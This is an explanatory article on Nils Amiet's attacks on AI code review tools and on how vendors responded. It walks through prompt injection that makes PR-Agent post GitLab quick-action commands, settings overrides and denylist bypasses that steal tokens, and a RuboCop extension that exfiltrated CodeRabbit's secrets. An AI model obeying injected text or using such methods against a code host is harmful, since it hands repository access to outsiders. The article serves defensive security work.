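# Nils Amiet on security engineering for AI developer tools

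## The research and the claim that vendors neglect basic security

Nils Amiet is a security researcher at Kudelski Security, which sells cybersecurity services. In 2024 and 2025 he found serious flaws in AI code review tools, which read proposed changes to software, use a language model to assess them, and post comments. One flaw would have let an attacker write to up to a million code repositories. Amiet and Nathan Hamiel, who directs research at the company, argue that the makers of AI developer tools have dropped security practices that the rest of the software industry learned long ago.

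### How an AI code review tool works

Most software teams keep their code in a repository on a host such as GitHub or GitLab. A developer who wants to change the code opens a pull request (GitLab calls it a merge request), a proposed change that others can comment on before anyone merges it. On a public project, strangers can comment too.

PR-Agent, the open-source tool that Amiet studied first, runs when someone opens a pull request or writes a comment containing a command such as "/ask". As Amiet showed in *AI Meets Git* (2024), the tool then copies the title, the branch name, the changed lines and the user's question into a prompt template. It sends the prompt to a language model and posts the answer as a new comment. CodeRabbit, a commercial competitor, also checks the changed files for errors and weaknesses using third-party static analysers, of which it supports dozens.

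To do this, the tool needs a key for the model provider and an access token for the code host, which lets software act on a repository with set permissions. Amiet (2024) noted in *Careful Where You Code* that even posting a comment on GitLab requires a token with at least the "Reporter" role. Many tools have far broader permissions. PR-Agent's installation guide recommended a GitHub setup with permission to write to the repository's contents, and CodeRabbit requests read and write access to the code in every repository a user selects, according to Amiet (2025) in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*.

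So the tool reads text that outsiders can write, and it has privileges that outsiders should not have. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, placing text in a model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker can also bypass the model and attack the ordinary software around it. The worst outcome of that second kind of attack is remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run code of the attacker's choice on someone else's machine.

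### The researchers and the sequence of work

Amiet's other work includes privacy, internet scanning and fuzzing, which means feeding a program unexpected input to make it fail. According to biographies from Kudelski Security, Hamiel has nearly 25 years of experience in security and leads the AI track on the review board of Black Hat, the conference where the two presented their findings. His team is part of a group that works on the company's future products and services, according to the same biographies. Kudelski Security therefore gains if customers come to think AI tools are dangerous. This interest is a reason to examine the two men's generalisations carefully, though it doesn't cast doubt on the flaws that vendors confirmed.

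Amiet told the Black Hat audience that Kudelski's own developers were using PR-Agent when the team found two vulnerabilities in it (SC Media, *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*, 2025). One let outsiders use the tool's permissions on GitLab, and the other let them steal its credentials. He published the vulnerabilities on 29 August 2024. By the time he spoke about them on 29 December at 38C3, a hacker congress in Hamburg, PR-Agent had become Qodo Merge and its maker, CodiumAI, had become Qodo.

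After that talk someone asked Amiet whether he had looked at CodeRabbit. Within weeks he had remote code execution on its production servers. In 2025 he also broke into Qodo Merge Pro, the hosted version of the first tool, and obtained an administrator key to a Qodo cloud account. He and Hamiel presented the collected findings at Black Hat in Las Vegas on 7 August 2025. Amiet published his detailed account of CodeRabbit on 19 August and his account of Qodo on 15 January 2026.

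Neither man has set the argument out as a list. Put together from their posts, talks and interviews, it comes to four claims:

1. Vendors of AI developer tools neglect ordinary application security. Both men say so outright.
2. Repository content and model output are untrusted input: data an attacker could have written, which a system must not obey or execute as it stands. This is largely an inference from the flaws Amiet describes and the repairs he proposes.
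3. The main defence should be a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact) together with least privilege, the rule that a program or credential gets only the permissions its task needs. Amiet recommends both. That he ranks them above model-level defences, which try to stop prompt injection through prompt wording, model training or filters, is again an inference.
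4. Organisations should vet a tool before they let it into their code. Amiet's 38C3 slides warn against using "the latest AI tool because it's cool".

### Speed over security

Hamiel has made the sharpest accusation of neglect. In The AI Summit's interview *Industry Veteran Nathan Hamiel Discusses AI Security Challenges and Opportunities* (2025), he found it odd that people cheer for products that amount to "remote code execution as a service" while praising CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for promoting programming languages that close off such attacks. He repeated the line at Black Hat, where, according to ReversingLabs, he criticized the "blind execution of input data" by tools that take in text from anywhere and run what comes out. He also told the interviewer that almost none of his and Amiet's cases had needed prompt injection. The GitLab flaw in PR-Agent was an exception. If he is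 right, vendors cannot excuse their neglect by saying that language models are new and nobody yet knows how to secure them.

Amiet attributes the neglect to commercial pressure, writing in his CodeRabbit post that in the race to market "many companies prioritize speed over security". At Black Hat, though, he conceded that many of the problems come from developers' lack of security knowledge, SC Media reported. In the abstract that accompanies the talk's recording, Hamiel and Amiet (2026) favour the harsher explanation, that developers "discarded" hard-won lessons "in favor of shiny new objects". It is rarely clear from the cases whether a company knew the risk and chose to ship anyway or its programmers had never learned about it.

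A flaw does not prove that a vendor neglected security. Amiet wrote "it happens to everyone" in his account of CodeRabbit, and again in *How We Exploited Qodo* (2026). If every vendor has vulnerabilities, better evidence is whether a vendor had prepared for one to be found and how it responded when that happened.

### What the vendors did with the reports

Amiet got no reply to his first report, which covered flaws in PR-Agent. According to the timeline in his post, he reached the tool's main developer on 18 July 2024, was referred to the person in charge of security, and emailed the report the same day. (His later slides date the first contact three days earlier.) Over the next two weeks he tried three other people at the company, then the developer again, then four people at once with a warning that he would publish, but nobody answered. In August a change to the code stopped his demonstration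 from working, apparently by accident, but by November it worked again. Amiet's slides from the end of December noted that renaming a product and a company "is not a valid patching strategy" and still listed the flaws as unfixed.

Qodo's account is more favorable. The company wrote that it had tried to engage with the researcher, that there were "misalignments in response timelines", and that it regretted the frustration. It merged fixes, including a longer denylist, which blocks listed inputs and allows all others, and set up a dedicated security contact. By adding the contact, Qodo conceded part of the complaint, since the abstract for the 2024 congress talk, 38C3's *AI Meets Git*, had mentioned "the lack of a way for security people to contact them".

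A year later, Qodo responded quickly. Amiet reported a critical flaw in Qodo Merge Pro in April 2025, and the company acknowledged it and pushed a fix the next day. The open-source version got its fix on 17 May. He reported another critical flaw in September, and by October Qodo had fixed everything he had found. Amiet praised the speed. But the September flaw exposed the same administrator key that had leaked in the spring, because Qodo had fixed the code but left the key working for months. Qodo said the key only gave access to a development environment with no customer data. Amiet replied with a list of resources with "prod" in their names, and Qodo said these were misnamed.

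Qodo's undated statement, *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure*, names no researcher but fits the September report. The company says it has replaced its credentials and brought in an outside security firm, and that it is hiring full-time application security staff. By then, Qodo was already selling a product with write access to its customers' code. Of all the vendor statements in these cases, this one most strongly supports the claim of neglect.

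CodeRabbit's case gives the least support to the claim that vendors neglect basic security. Amiet reported his finding on 24 January 2025, and the company acknowledged it that day. It switched off the analyser he had exploited, replaced its secrets within hours and confirmed a permanent fix on 30 January. Its chief executive wrote in *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that the report had come in through the company's disclosure programme and that no customer data was accessed. That is hard to reconcile with Hamiel's remark at Black Hat that AI makers "provide no way to report vulnerabilities", if he meant all of them. CodeRabbit had also already built a sandbox, so it had not ignored security, though running one analyser outside the sandbox was a grave mistake.

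Some vendors, in Amiet's words, "never responded at all," and their products were still vulnerable in August 2025. This would be the strongest evidence in his record that vendors neglect basic security, but it is also the least documented. He did not name these vendors or say how many there were. The omission is defensible because it protects users of unpatched tools, but it means outsiders cannot check the claim.

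### How many tools, and which ones

The claim is about vendors in general, so it matters how many tools the two men tested and how many passed. Conference Intel's *Hack to the Future* (2025), a secondary summary of the Black Hat talk, reports that they tested "over a dozen" tools and that all were vulnerable. An "AI review" on the same page makes the much stronger claim that every tool allowed remote code execution. Neither the official abstract nor *Hack To The Future Slides And Content* (Hamiel, 2025), the notice released with the slides, gives a count. The figure may be right, but it is too weakly sourced to support a failure rate.

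Amiet chose his targets casually. He looked at PR-Agent because colleagues used it, CodeRabbit because a stranger suggested it, and Qodo Merge Pro because he came across it. He stayed with CodeRabbit because its permissions resembled those of PR-Agent, which he had already broken. Choosing targets this way is sensible for finding vulnerabilities, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. The targets were not obscure, however. CodeRabbit was the most installed AI-assisted app on GitHub's marketplace, with over 80,000 installations, and Qodo Merge Pro had more than 15,000.

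### Independent audits

Three later investigations by other people widen the sample. The security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months on AI-powered development environments (IDEs), the programs in which developers write code. The Hacker News (2025) reported that he found more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of which received identifiers in the public CVE catalogue. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. Marzouk, who named the collection IDEsaster, said several attack chains worked on "each and every AI IDE tested".

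His result supports Hamiel and Amiet's claim that the problem is widespread, but complicates their claim that it comes from neglecting basic security. The attacks combine prompt injection with legitimate features of the editor, and the Resilient Cyber podcast episode *Exploiting AI IDEs* introduces them as a "novel vulnerability class". Missing a new kind of attack is more excusable than forgetting a known one.

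In *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) of the security firm Cymulate reported flaws in five coding tools that were closer to traditional software vulnerabilities. On Windows, four of the tools looked for helper programs in the project folder before the trusted system folders, so a malicious file with the right name could run in a helper's place. The fifth, Amazon's Kiro, let the model rewrite settings that trigger commands when a project opens.

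The vendors' responses varied as much as they had for Amiet. Amazon fixed its flaw and published an advisory. GitHub paid a bounty but rated the problem low and did not commit to a fix. Google accepted that the issue was valid but had not released a patch when the researchers published. Cursor closed its report after eight days, saying it "lacks an attack vector", and OpenAI closed its own, arguing that an attacker able to replace the file would already have access to the system. The researchers replied that the file can arrive inside a repository the developer downloads. Their argument is stronger on this point, since developers often download other people's repositories. Cymulate, however, sells simulations of these same attacks.

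Large vendors do describe their own security work. In *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, Lazzaro (2025) quoted Google as saying it trains its models to resist prompt injection and runs policy checks before an agent acts, and GitHub as saying it scans responses for secrets and prevents irreversible changes. Lazzaro noted that, as of December 2025, no breach of an AI coding tool had led to a wide-scale attack.

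The third audit provides the clearest case of vendors putting speed ahead of security. Kennedy (2026), in *Hacking your life with AI can get you hacked*, written for the security company Endor Labs, reported 14 critical or high-severity flaws across seven platforms for building AI agents and automated workflows, with at least one in each. In NocoBase, the instruction that switches on a protective layer was disabled, with a note in the code to finish it later. By August 2026, vendors had fixed seven of the flaws in code. Another vendor eliminated one by removing the affected component, shortly before abandoning the product. The makers of Dify and Kestra closed three reports as intended behaviour, Apache Airflow changed only its documentation, and the status of the last two flaws was unclear.

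Kestra and Airflow both answered at first that their products are meant to execute code and that operators are responsible for securing their own installations. Kennedy thinks most of that argument holds. A workflow platform that didn't run its users' scripts would be useless. But Kennedy says the argument fails where the defences it assumes are missing. Kestra's maintainer said only trusted users may create and run workflows, yet Kestra's web triggers accept requests without a login by default, so a stranger could start a vulnerable workflow. Airflow's beginner's guide taught a dangerous pattern that another page of its documentation said never to use.

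Airflow is also older than the current language models, which points to a gap in the evidence. None of these investigations compares AI tools with similar non-AI software audited with equal effort. They show that well-known kinds of flaws occur in popular AI developer tools and that some vendors handle reports badly. It is still unclear whether AI vendors are worse than other software companies of the same age and size.

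Kestra's defence applies less well to code review tools than to Kestra itself. Customers install these tools to have strangers' code reviewed. Running that code on a server that holds the keys to other customers' repositories is not part of the service, and CodeRabbit, to its credit, never argued that it was.

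## Repository content and model output as untrusted input

A code review tool has to read strangers' text, so its security depends on what that text can cause. In Amiet's cases, attackers had three channels. They could write text that the model reads, such as a question or a line of changed code. They could get the model to write text that another system acts on. They could also write a comment or file that ordinary code parses as settings, in which case the model's behavior made no difference.

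The two flaws that Amiet found in PR-Agent in 2024, CVE-2024-51355 and CVE-2024-51356, did their damage after the model had read its input, one through the model's output and the other through the settings. Discussions of prompt injection tend to concentrate on what the model reads. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*, for example, lists files, comments, merge request descriptions, outside data sources and the output of other tools as places where attackers hide instructions.

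### Model output that GitLab ran as a command

Amiet's slides showed that PR-Agent put a fixed system prompt, which told the model it must answer, before the template containing the user's question. The tool inserted the question unchanged, so a user could ask for an answer with specific wording and the tool would post it. On most websites, this would do little harm.

GitLab has "quick actions", text commands that start with a slash on a line of their own. GitLab runs them automatically when someone saves a comment. When PR-Agent posted a comment, GitLab applied the permissions of PR-Agent's access token. A stranger with no rights in a public project could therefore ask PR-Agent a question that made the model put a command in its answer, and GitLab would run it. The damage depended on the token's role. The minimum "Reporter" role limited it, but some projects might have given the tool a developer's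 or maintainer's role.

Amiet found that he could approve a merge request this way. He could also close it, rename it, change its target branch, assign people to it or lock its discussion. He could not merge it, because GitLab accepts the merge command only when the request that posts the comment also includes the hash of the latest commit on the source branch as a separate parameter. The web page supplies this hash when a person clicks "Merge", but PR-Agent never sends it, and the attacker controlled only the text of the comment.

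An approval still matters, because some projects require a minimum number of them before anyone can merge. An outsider could have added one to his own change, though somebody with the right to merge would still have had to merge it. PR-Agent had no protection of its own, but a detail of GitLab's interface kept the flaw from being worse.

Qodo played down the problem in its statement on the 2024 findings. It said one of the attacks worked only with GPT-4, while PR-Agent's default model had been Claude for over three months. This must mean the GitLab attack, since the other one doesn't depend on the model. The defence is weak because users choose their own model, and Qodo's undated installation page, *Github*, offers an OpenAI setup as its basic example. Qodo also wrote that the flaws did not affect private repositories or enterprise customers, but later in the statement it conceded that an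 enterprise customer's own staff could have attempted prompt injection. Amiet had warned of this risk, saying a rogue employee could use the tool to gain permissions.

Qodo's fix stopped answers to questions from starting with a slash. Amiet had proposed a broader rule in his slides, that the tool should refuse to post any comment containing a quick action. The difference could matter because GitLab looks for commands on separate lines, so a check on the first character alone would miss a command below a harmless first line. The code may do more than Qodo's description suggests, since the tests PeterDaveHello proposed in *test*, a pull request from May 2026, cover protections against GitLab's quick actions as well as the cleaning of slash commands.

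### A comment that changed the tool's settings

Amiet came across the other flaw while trying PR-Agent's command for updating a changelog. One of the tool's replies showed that a comment could include options for the command. This is a reasonable convenience, but the code let a comment change any of the tool's settings, including the addresses of the code host and the model provider. It split the comment into words, and if a word had the form of a setting's name and a value, it changed that setting.

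An attacker could therefore replace GitLab's address with that of their own server, and PR-Agent would send its GitLab access token there. The attacker could put the setting inside an HTML comment, which GitLab does not display, so that other people saw only an innocent question about the code. Amiet described the same method for stealing GitHub tokens and the keys to OpenAI's and Azure's models. The attack would have worked even if the model had resisted prompt injection perfectly.

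The first installation method in PR-Agent's guide was a GitHub Action, an automated job that GitHub runs when something happens in the repository. GitHub creates a new token for each job, and the token expires when the job ends, or after 24 hours at most. The stolen token stayed valid while the job waited for a reply from the attacker's server. The server could therefore use it immediately, even though its short lifetime should have made it nearly useless to an attacker.

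The guide's example configuration let this token write to the repository's contents, so anyone who could comment on a pull request could use it to add, change or delete files, or replace the downloads of a published release with malware.

GitHub requires a separate permission to change the folder that defines a project's automated jobs. Amiet got around this in a simplified reconstruction of the setup at laos, a blockchain project, by overwriting an ordinary build file outside that folder. When the project's release job ran the file, he could capture the credentials the job used to publish software. The laos developers had left out the guide's recommended permissions, perhaps to be safer, but GitHub's defaults were permissive for repositories created before 2023, as theirs was. Their token could therefore do more than the guide's permissions would have allowed, including starting the release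 job.

Amiet searched GitHub and found over 150 projects that ran PR-Agent as an Action. His slides list some that he considered affected, including software for self-driving vehicles and a repository of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The instructions on the later installation page still give the Action write access to repository contents. When PR-Agent is set up as a GitHub App instead, Qodo asks only for read access to contents, which suggests that reviewing code doesn't require write access to them.

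### The denylist and the ways past it

Amiet suggested a denylist of settings in his 2024 post. Qodo's fix forbade sixteen setting names, including those for addresses, tokens and private keys, and it blocked his original attack.

Qodo's check failed because of Dynaconf, the library PR-Agent uses to manage its settings. Dynaconf evaluates values that begin with certain markers. It can unpack text into a group of settings, or evaluate an expression and store the result. Amiet submitted the GitHub settings as a single value, so Qodo's check found none of the forbidden names it searched for in the comment. Dynaconf then unpacked the value into settings that included the attacker's address.

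Qodo responded by adding another name to the list. Amiet's next version again avoided every listed name, this time with an expression that changed the settings directly while Dynaconf was evaluating it. "This cat and mouse game could have continued forever at this rate", he wrote. He was probably right, because Qodo checked the text of the comment while Dynaconf acted on what the text became after evaluation, and no list of names could fix that mismatch.

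After reporting the second bypass, Amiet moved on to Qodo Merge Pro. He reached the same library feature through a settings file in a repository, which a filter on comments could not block, and first obtained the company's AWS key this way. Qodo switched the feature off only after he reported this, and doing so took one environment variable. Amiet wrote that this "finally fixes the root issue".

It fixed one root issue. A few months later, while writing up the case, he looked at Dynaconf's website again and noticed that a settings file could include other files, including Python programs, which the library would run. He still needed to get his own program onto the server. Qodo Merge Pro had recently gained a tool that answers questions about a project's documentation by briefly copying the documentation onto the server, so he put his program among those files. The attack depended on timing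 and worked on his second attempt, giving him remote code execution on a production server. In its statement about a flaw of this kind, Qodo said it had found no indication that anyone had exploited it.

In the last repair, a pull request merged on 30 October 2025, project collaborator sharoneyal (2025) turned off Dynaconf's default loaders and replaced them with a custom 167-line loader. It accepts only one type of settings file, limits the file's size and nesting, and rejects directives that pull in other files or loaders. The list of rejected directives is another denylist, but a name missing from it should do less damage than before because the default loaders are off and only one file type is allowed. The old list of forbidden settings also remains, and the tests PeterDaveHello proposed still check it. By the time the pull request was merged, Qodo had announced that it was handing PR-Agent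 over to a community organisation.

### Fixing the root cause

Amiet concluded in 2026 that blocking an exploit "may only be solving half of the problem", and that developers should cover every variant and repair the underlying cause. They should also review the libraries they depend on and ask what an attacker could do with each feature. In Qodo's case the two recommendations are connected, because its list would have been a tolerable defence if Dynaconf only stored values, and Qodo's programmers seem to have assumed that it did.

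Amiet had suggested the denylist himself, so the rule also corrects his earlier advice. It is harder to apply than it sounds, because people can disagree about what the root cause is. Amiet located it in Dynaconf's evaluation of values, but the same library later turned out to have another dangerous feature. One could argue that the root cause was letting strangers write to the tool's settings at all. In his December 2024 slides, Amiet comes close to this view when he tells developers not to let comments override critical options.

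If that is the root cause, a better fix is an allowlist that lets comments set a few harmless options and refuses everything else. Documentation for Qodo's newer review product suggests a similar approach. Qodo's *Extra instructions* lists two parameters that a comment can set, and both only add guidelines for the review. If the product refuses all others, a comment can no longer change an address or a token. Prompt injection remains possible because the added guidelines still reach the model.

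Reviewing every feature of every library is a lot of work for a small team, and most will not do it. They can save effort by reviewing only the few libraries that handle outsiders' text, and by preferring simple ones. Dynaconf's public documentation described its features, and Amiet found the last of them by reading it.

### What "untrusted" can require of a reviewer

A code review tool can't refuse all untrusted input, because the code it reviews is itself untrusted. Amiet doesn't say exactly what limits the tool needs, but his cases suggest that it may read anything as long as it doesn't run what it reads, doesn't let outsiders change its settings, and checks its output before another system acts on it.

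The ban on running code is the clearest of these, and it covers configuration files as well as programs. Amiet got into CodeRabbit through a configuration file for RuboCop, one of its analysers. A more recent case involves PraisonAI, a Python package for building AI agents. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-60089*, versions before 1.6.78 automatically loaded a settings file from the project folder, and that file could set where the agent's response was written, so a downloaded project could overwrite files elsewhere on the developer's machine. A tool that loads a settings file from a stranger's repository has to treat it as carefully as code.

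Settings are harder to handle because projects have good reasons to configure their reviewer. Maintainers, unlike passing commenters, should decide how strict it is, and a file in the repository is a convenient place to do so. On a hosted service, though, even a repository's owner is an outsider. Amiet attacked Qodo Merge Pro from his own repositories, using settings files he had every right to write. That right let him configure reviews of his own code, but gave him no authority over a server that also handled other customers' code. It is sensible to set permissions separately for each setting, so that an owner may choose the review instructions but not which files the vendor's server loads.

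Output checks work best when the dangerous content has a fixed form. A GitLab command is a slash and a known word on a separate line, so a few lines of ordinary code can find it whichever model wrote the answer. Guardrail filters, which try to judge whether an input is malicious or an output unacceptable, are less certain. Amiet recommended one, NeMo Guardrails, to make the GitLab attack harder, but said it was "likely not 100% bulletproof". He thought prompt injection was the harder of the two flaws to fix completely, because the tool can't answer the user's question without putting it in the prompt. GitLab's *Prompt guardrails* describes a gateway the company uses to detect injection attempts and log or block them. Such filters are worth having, but a vendor that can check for the forbidden command directly should do that first.

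Neither kind of check reliably catches a false review. If an attacker gets the model to call a malicious change safe, the output is ordinary prose with no command in it, and a busy maintainer may believe it. In some projects, a maintainer may not read the review before the change is approved. One of the sixteen settings on Qodo's denylist turns on automatic approval, and where a project has enabled such a feature, a favorable review from the model is enough to produce an approval. The only dependable check is then to require a person's approval as well.

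## Isolation, limited credentials and the decision to grant access

A tool that regularly reads hostile code may eventually run some of it. The harm then depends on what that code can reach, such as keys, databases and other customers' repositories. In Amiet's attack on CodeRabbit, the program he ran was trivial, and nearly all the danger came from the secrets it could reach.

### From a configuration file to a private key

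Amiet signed up for a free trial of CodeRabbit and connected his own private repository. He learned from CodeRabbit's documentation that the service ran RuboCop, a Ruby code checker, and passed it any RuboCop configuration file in the repository. Such a file can name an extension, which is a Ruby file that RuboCop loads and executes. He opened a pull request containing a configuration file, an extension, and enough ordinary Ruby code that CodeRabbit would not skip the check.

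CodeRabbit ran RuboCop on a production server, and RuboCop ran the extension, which collected the server's environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts) and sent them to a machine Amiet controlled. The variables contained many secrets, including keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the address and password of CodeRabbit's database, and the private key of its GitHub app.

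A GitHub app is an integration that users install on their accounts and connect to their repositories. It has its own identity, which it proves with a private key. Anyone who holds the key can list the app's installations and create an access token for each one. Amiet could therefore have copied customers' private repositories, changed their code, or replaced their published downloads with malware. He could also have looked up a specific customer by name. CodeRabbit uses its own product, so he looked up the company and obtained a list of its private repositories.

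While the extension was running, CodeRabbit's model reviewed the pull request and posted a comment that correctly warned of a critical security risk. The attack succeeded anyway, because the service ran RuboCop without waiting for the model's review. This is the closest thing in Amiet's work to direct evidence for his inferred ranking of isolation above model-level defences.

### Where the attack could have failed

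CodeRabbit could have stopped the attack at its first step by ignoring configuration files from repositories and using its own. Customers would have disliked this, since projects have their own coding rules. CodeRabbit could also have rejected any configuration that named an extension, but any update to one of its many analysers could add a new way to run code. Amiet thought that blocking every such way "sounds like an impossible task", and Qodo's experience with its denylist suggests he was right.

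Amiet assumed that the attacker's code would run, so he recommended that the vendor put each analyser in a sandbox, give it only the information it needs, and pass it no environment variables. The sandbox would have kept the extension off the production server, and without the variables it would have had nothing to steal even there. He also recommended letting the sandbox contact only approved hosts, or none if the analyser can work offline. With that restriction alone, the extension could have read the secrets but not sent them to his machine.

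The private key needed its own protection. GitHub advises app makers to keep it in a key vault, a service for storing secrets, and to make it "sign-only". The app can then use the vault to sign with the key, but GitHub notes that nobody can read the key back out. GitHub also warns that an attacker who gets into a program's environment can read a key stored there, as happened to CodeRabbit.

A sign-only vault would not have stopped Amiet completely. If the server had permission to request signatures, his code could have requested them too, but only while it was running there, and he could not have copied the key. The method also works only for secrets used for signing. In a discussion of the attack on the Hacker News forum, one commenter pointed out that any other secret, such as a database password, has to pass from the vault to the application at some point. The vendor has to isolate the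 programs that use such secrets from those that handle customers' code.

### The figure of one million repositories

Amiet put "Write Access on 1M Repositories" in the title of his post. He took the number from CodeRabbit's website, which advertised a million repositories in review. As he acknowledged, this probably included repositories on GitLab and on customers' own servers, which the GitHub key could not open. (He found a GitLab token as well, but did not say what it could reach.)

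The app had more than 80,000 installations on GitHub, each covering one or more repositories. For the key to give access to a million repositories, the average installation would have had to cover about twelve. That is plausible for companies with many projects, but nobody has published the count. Amiet queried only a couple of installations, because checking them all would have taken thousands of requests in CodeRabbit's name and might have disrupted the service. A million is best read as an upper estimate. Even with access to fewer repositories, an attacker could do enormous damage through a few widely used projects.

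Amiet also made a small error in saying that the access tokens last at most ten minutes. According to GitHub, they last an hour. The ten-minute limit in GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)* applies to the signed credential an app uses to request an access token, and he probably confused the two. The difference hardly matters while an attacker can use the private key to make new tokens. It could matter after the vendor replaces the key, because a token made just before then may still work unless the vendor revokes it too.

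### A sandbox with one tool left outside

CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, called sandboxes "standard practice" at the company. According to CodeRabbit, an audit after the report found that RuboCop was the only service running outside them. Amiet's advice is still sound, but a vendor that follows it also needs a way to ensure that every tool is sandboxed. CodeRabbit now runs automated checks that block any service from deploying outside the sandbox.

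A commenter on Hacker News proposed a better default: start every program without secrets and require an extra step for the few that need them. If a programmer forgets about a tool, it may not work, but it can't leak any secrets. When programs get secrets by default, a forgotten tool still works, so nobody notices the mistake.

CodeRabbit called the omission an oversight without explaining it further. A reader replying to curuinor, a CodeRabbit employee who answered questions on the forum, guessed that the company had considered RuboCop safe because static analysers are supposed to read code without running it, which would be an understandable mistake. By April 2025 at the latest, the company knew that RuboCop needed a sandbox. In *50% faster merge and 50% fewer bugs*, a post on Google's cloud blog, Giannini and Gill (2025) named RuboCop as an analyser for which sandboxing is "especially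 critical", because it accepts untrusted plugins. They did not mention that it had been running without a sandbox three months earlier.

In September 2025, *Our security posture* (Gill, Khanna and Loker, 2025) described a design close to what Amiet had recommended. Each review runs in a sandbox whose only secret is a short-lived token for one repository, and the sandbox cannot reach CodeRabbit's internal network. The design is less strict than Amiet's advice in one respect, since tools may still connect to the internet "when required".

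Gill and colleagues' claim that an attacker who broke into the sandbox would find "nothing of value" is too strong. Amiet attacked from his own repository, so a token for it would have given him nothing new. But if the token in the sandbox carries the app's permission to write code, a stranger who opens a pull request on somebody else's project could steal it and change the project. GitHub lets an app limit each token's permissions as well as the repositories it covers, so CodeRabbit could put a read-only token in the sandbox. Gill and colleagues did not say whether it does.

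Another option, which Prashanth Pai of CodeRabbit described in conference slides, is to keep real credentials out of the sandbox (Pai, in *LLMs Behind Bars*). The sandbox receives a fake credential, and a proxy outside replaces it with the real one when a request leaves. Pai starts from an even more pessimistic assumption than Amiet does: "Assume exfil is always possible" ("exfil" means smuggling data out). Malicious code could still make any request the proxy allows, but it could not steal the credential and use it elsewhere.

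Starting a sandbox adds negligible delay to a code review that takes several minutes. Pai reported that CodeRabbit starts 500,000 sandboxes a day, which run more than 50 third-party tools and take about 0.7 seconds each to start. Building such a system is harder for a small company, but hosting providers have begun to offer ready-made ones. Pei and Block (2026), in *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes*, announced built-in sandboxes on the Google service that CodeRabbit had used, where developers previously had to build their own. Cost is becoming a weaker reason for vendors to go without a sandbox, though even a good one can't stop an AI agent from misusing permissions that it needs for its work.

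### The administrator key that leaked twice

The key that Qodo left working from April to September 2025 was for its Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. In April, Amiet wrote a settings file that made Qodo Merge Pro copy its environment variables into an ordinary setting. He then used a command that displays the tool's settings in a comment. The command left out settings with names such as "token" or "private_key", but the AWS key was now inside a setting with a harmless name, so the tool printed it. When he found the key again in September, it still had full administrator rights, which allowed its holder to read stored secrets and create or delete servers.

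Amiet doubted Qodo's claim that the key gave access only to a development environment. Seven of the stored secrets and one of the servers had "prod" in their names, and he thought development and production might overlap. Qodo answered that the names were wrong, which outsiders cannot check.

The dispute matters most for the April leak, when Amiet had only the AWS key. In September, he controlled the production server, which had access to customers' code, so he could have reached their repositories without the key. If Qodo is right, an attacker with only the key could have run up a large bill and damaged the company's development work, but might not have reached any customer. If Amiet's suspicion is right, the attacker could have reached customers' repositories at any time in the five months between April and September.

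Even by Qodo's own account, the company broke the rule of least privilege. A production server that reviews customers' code has no obvious need for administrator rights over a development environment. Amiet also argued that a company should replace a leaked secret immediately, even if the person who found it is honest, and then replace every other secret that the leaked one gave access to. This is probably the easiest of his recommendations to follow, and Qodo's failure to do it is harder to excuse than the flaws in its code.

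### What a customer can refuse

Customers can't repair a vendor's servers, but they can decide what the vendor can access. On GitHub, however, the app's maker chooses which permissions to request. GitHub lists them during installation, and the customer must grant all of them or not install the app. For example, a customer who wants CodeRabbit's reviews can't refuse it permission to write code.

The customer chooses whether the app can access all repositories or only selected ones. If the app's maker later asks for more permissions, the customer can refuse and the app keeps its existing ones, although GitHub warns that it may not work as expected. CodeRabbit's *Upgrading permissions* advises customers who notice missing features to accept the new permissions. Customers can also change the selected repositories later, or suspend or uninstall the app. GitHub recommends reviewing installed apps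 periodically.

A careful vendor may still need to request write access. CodeRabbit's app can add tests and fixes to a pull request, which involves writing code. Another review tool only displays changes and comments, but it needs write access to code because GitHub requires that permission to mark a comment thread as resolved, according to Crocodile's *GitHub Permissions*. GitHub's permission rules therefore cause some of the excess access, and vendors can reduce the rest by offering more than one app. OX Security, whose product scans code and can optionally fix what it finds, has two variants of its GitHub app. Customers who only want reviews could ask their vendor for a variant with fewer permissions.

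Customers have more control over tools that run as a GitHub Action, as PR-Agent often does. The customer's workflow file sets the permissions of the job's token, so Amiet advised projects not to grant it write access to code. He also told them to change the default permissions, which apply when the file specifies none, to the restricted setting.

Vetting in an organisation also requires someone to review a tool before a colleague installs it. Until recently, anyone with administrator rights on a repository, including an outside collaborator, could install an app there if it requested only repository permissions. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added a setting that lets only the organisation's owners install apps. Another control, which became generally available the following month, lets owners limit or switch off requests for new apps (GitHub's *Controlling who can request apps for your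 organization is now generally available* (2026)). An organisation that wants to vet its tools should turn on the December setting, since otherwise its rules depend on every repository administrator following them.

### A worked check

At the end of his 2024 talk, Amiet told projects to check the permissions they give a tool and the default permissions of their workflows. Elsewhere in the slides, he criticised PR-Agent's instructions for version pinning (fixing a tool to a chosen release) and said that projects and vendors should have a security contact. His remedy for CodeRabbit suggests a fifth item, the vendor's isolation. The table applies all five to PR-Agent and CodeRabbit, roughly as they were when he attacked them.

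| Check | PR-Agent as a GitHub Action, 2024 | CodeRabbit's hosted app, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions requested | Guide recommends write access to code; the customer can remove it | Write access to code; the customer cannot remove it |
| Default workflow permissions | Write access in repositories created before about 2023 | Not relevant, as the app does not run as a workflow |
| Version pinning | Old instructions did not work; new ones always fetched the latest version | Not available, as the vendor updates the service |
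| Security contact | No reply to Amiet's report | Working disclosure programme |
| Isolation | Runs in the customer's own GitHub job, with that job's token | Sandboxes, with RuboCop outside them |

A customer who pins a release also keeps its flaws until they update. PR-Agent's users needed the May 2025 release to get one of Qodo's fixes, and anyone who had pinned an earlier version had to change it by hand. Pinning is useful if somebody reads the release notes and updates regularly. A small project without such a person may well be safer on the latest version.

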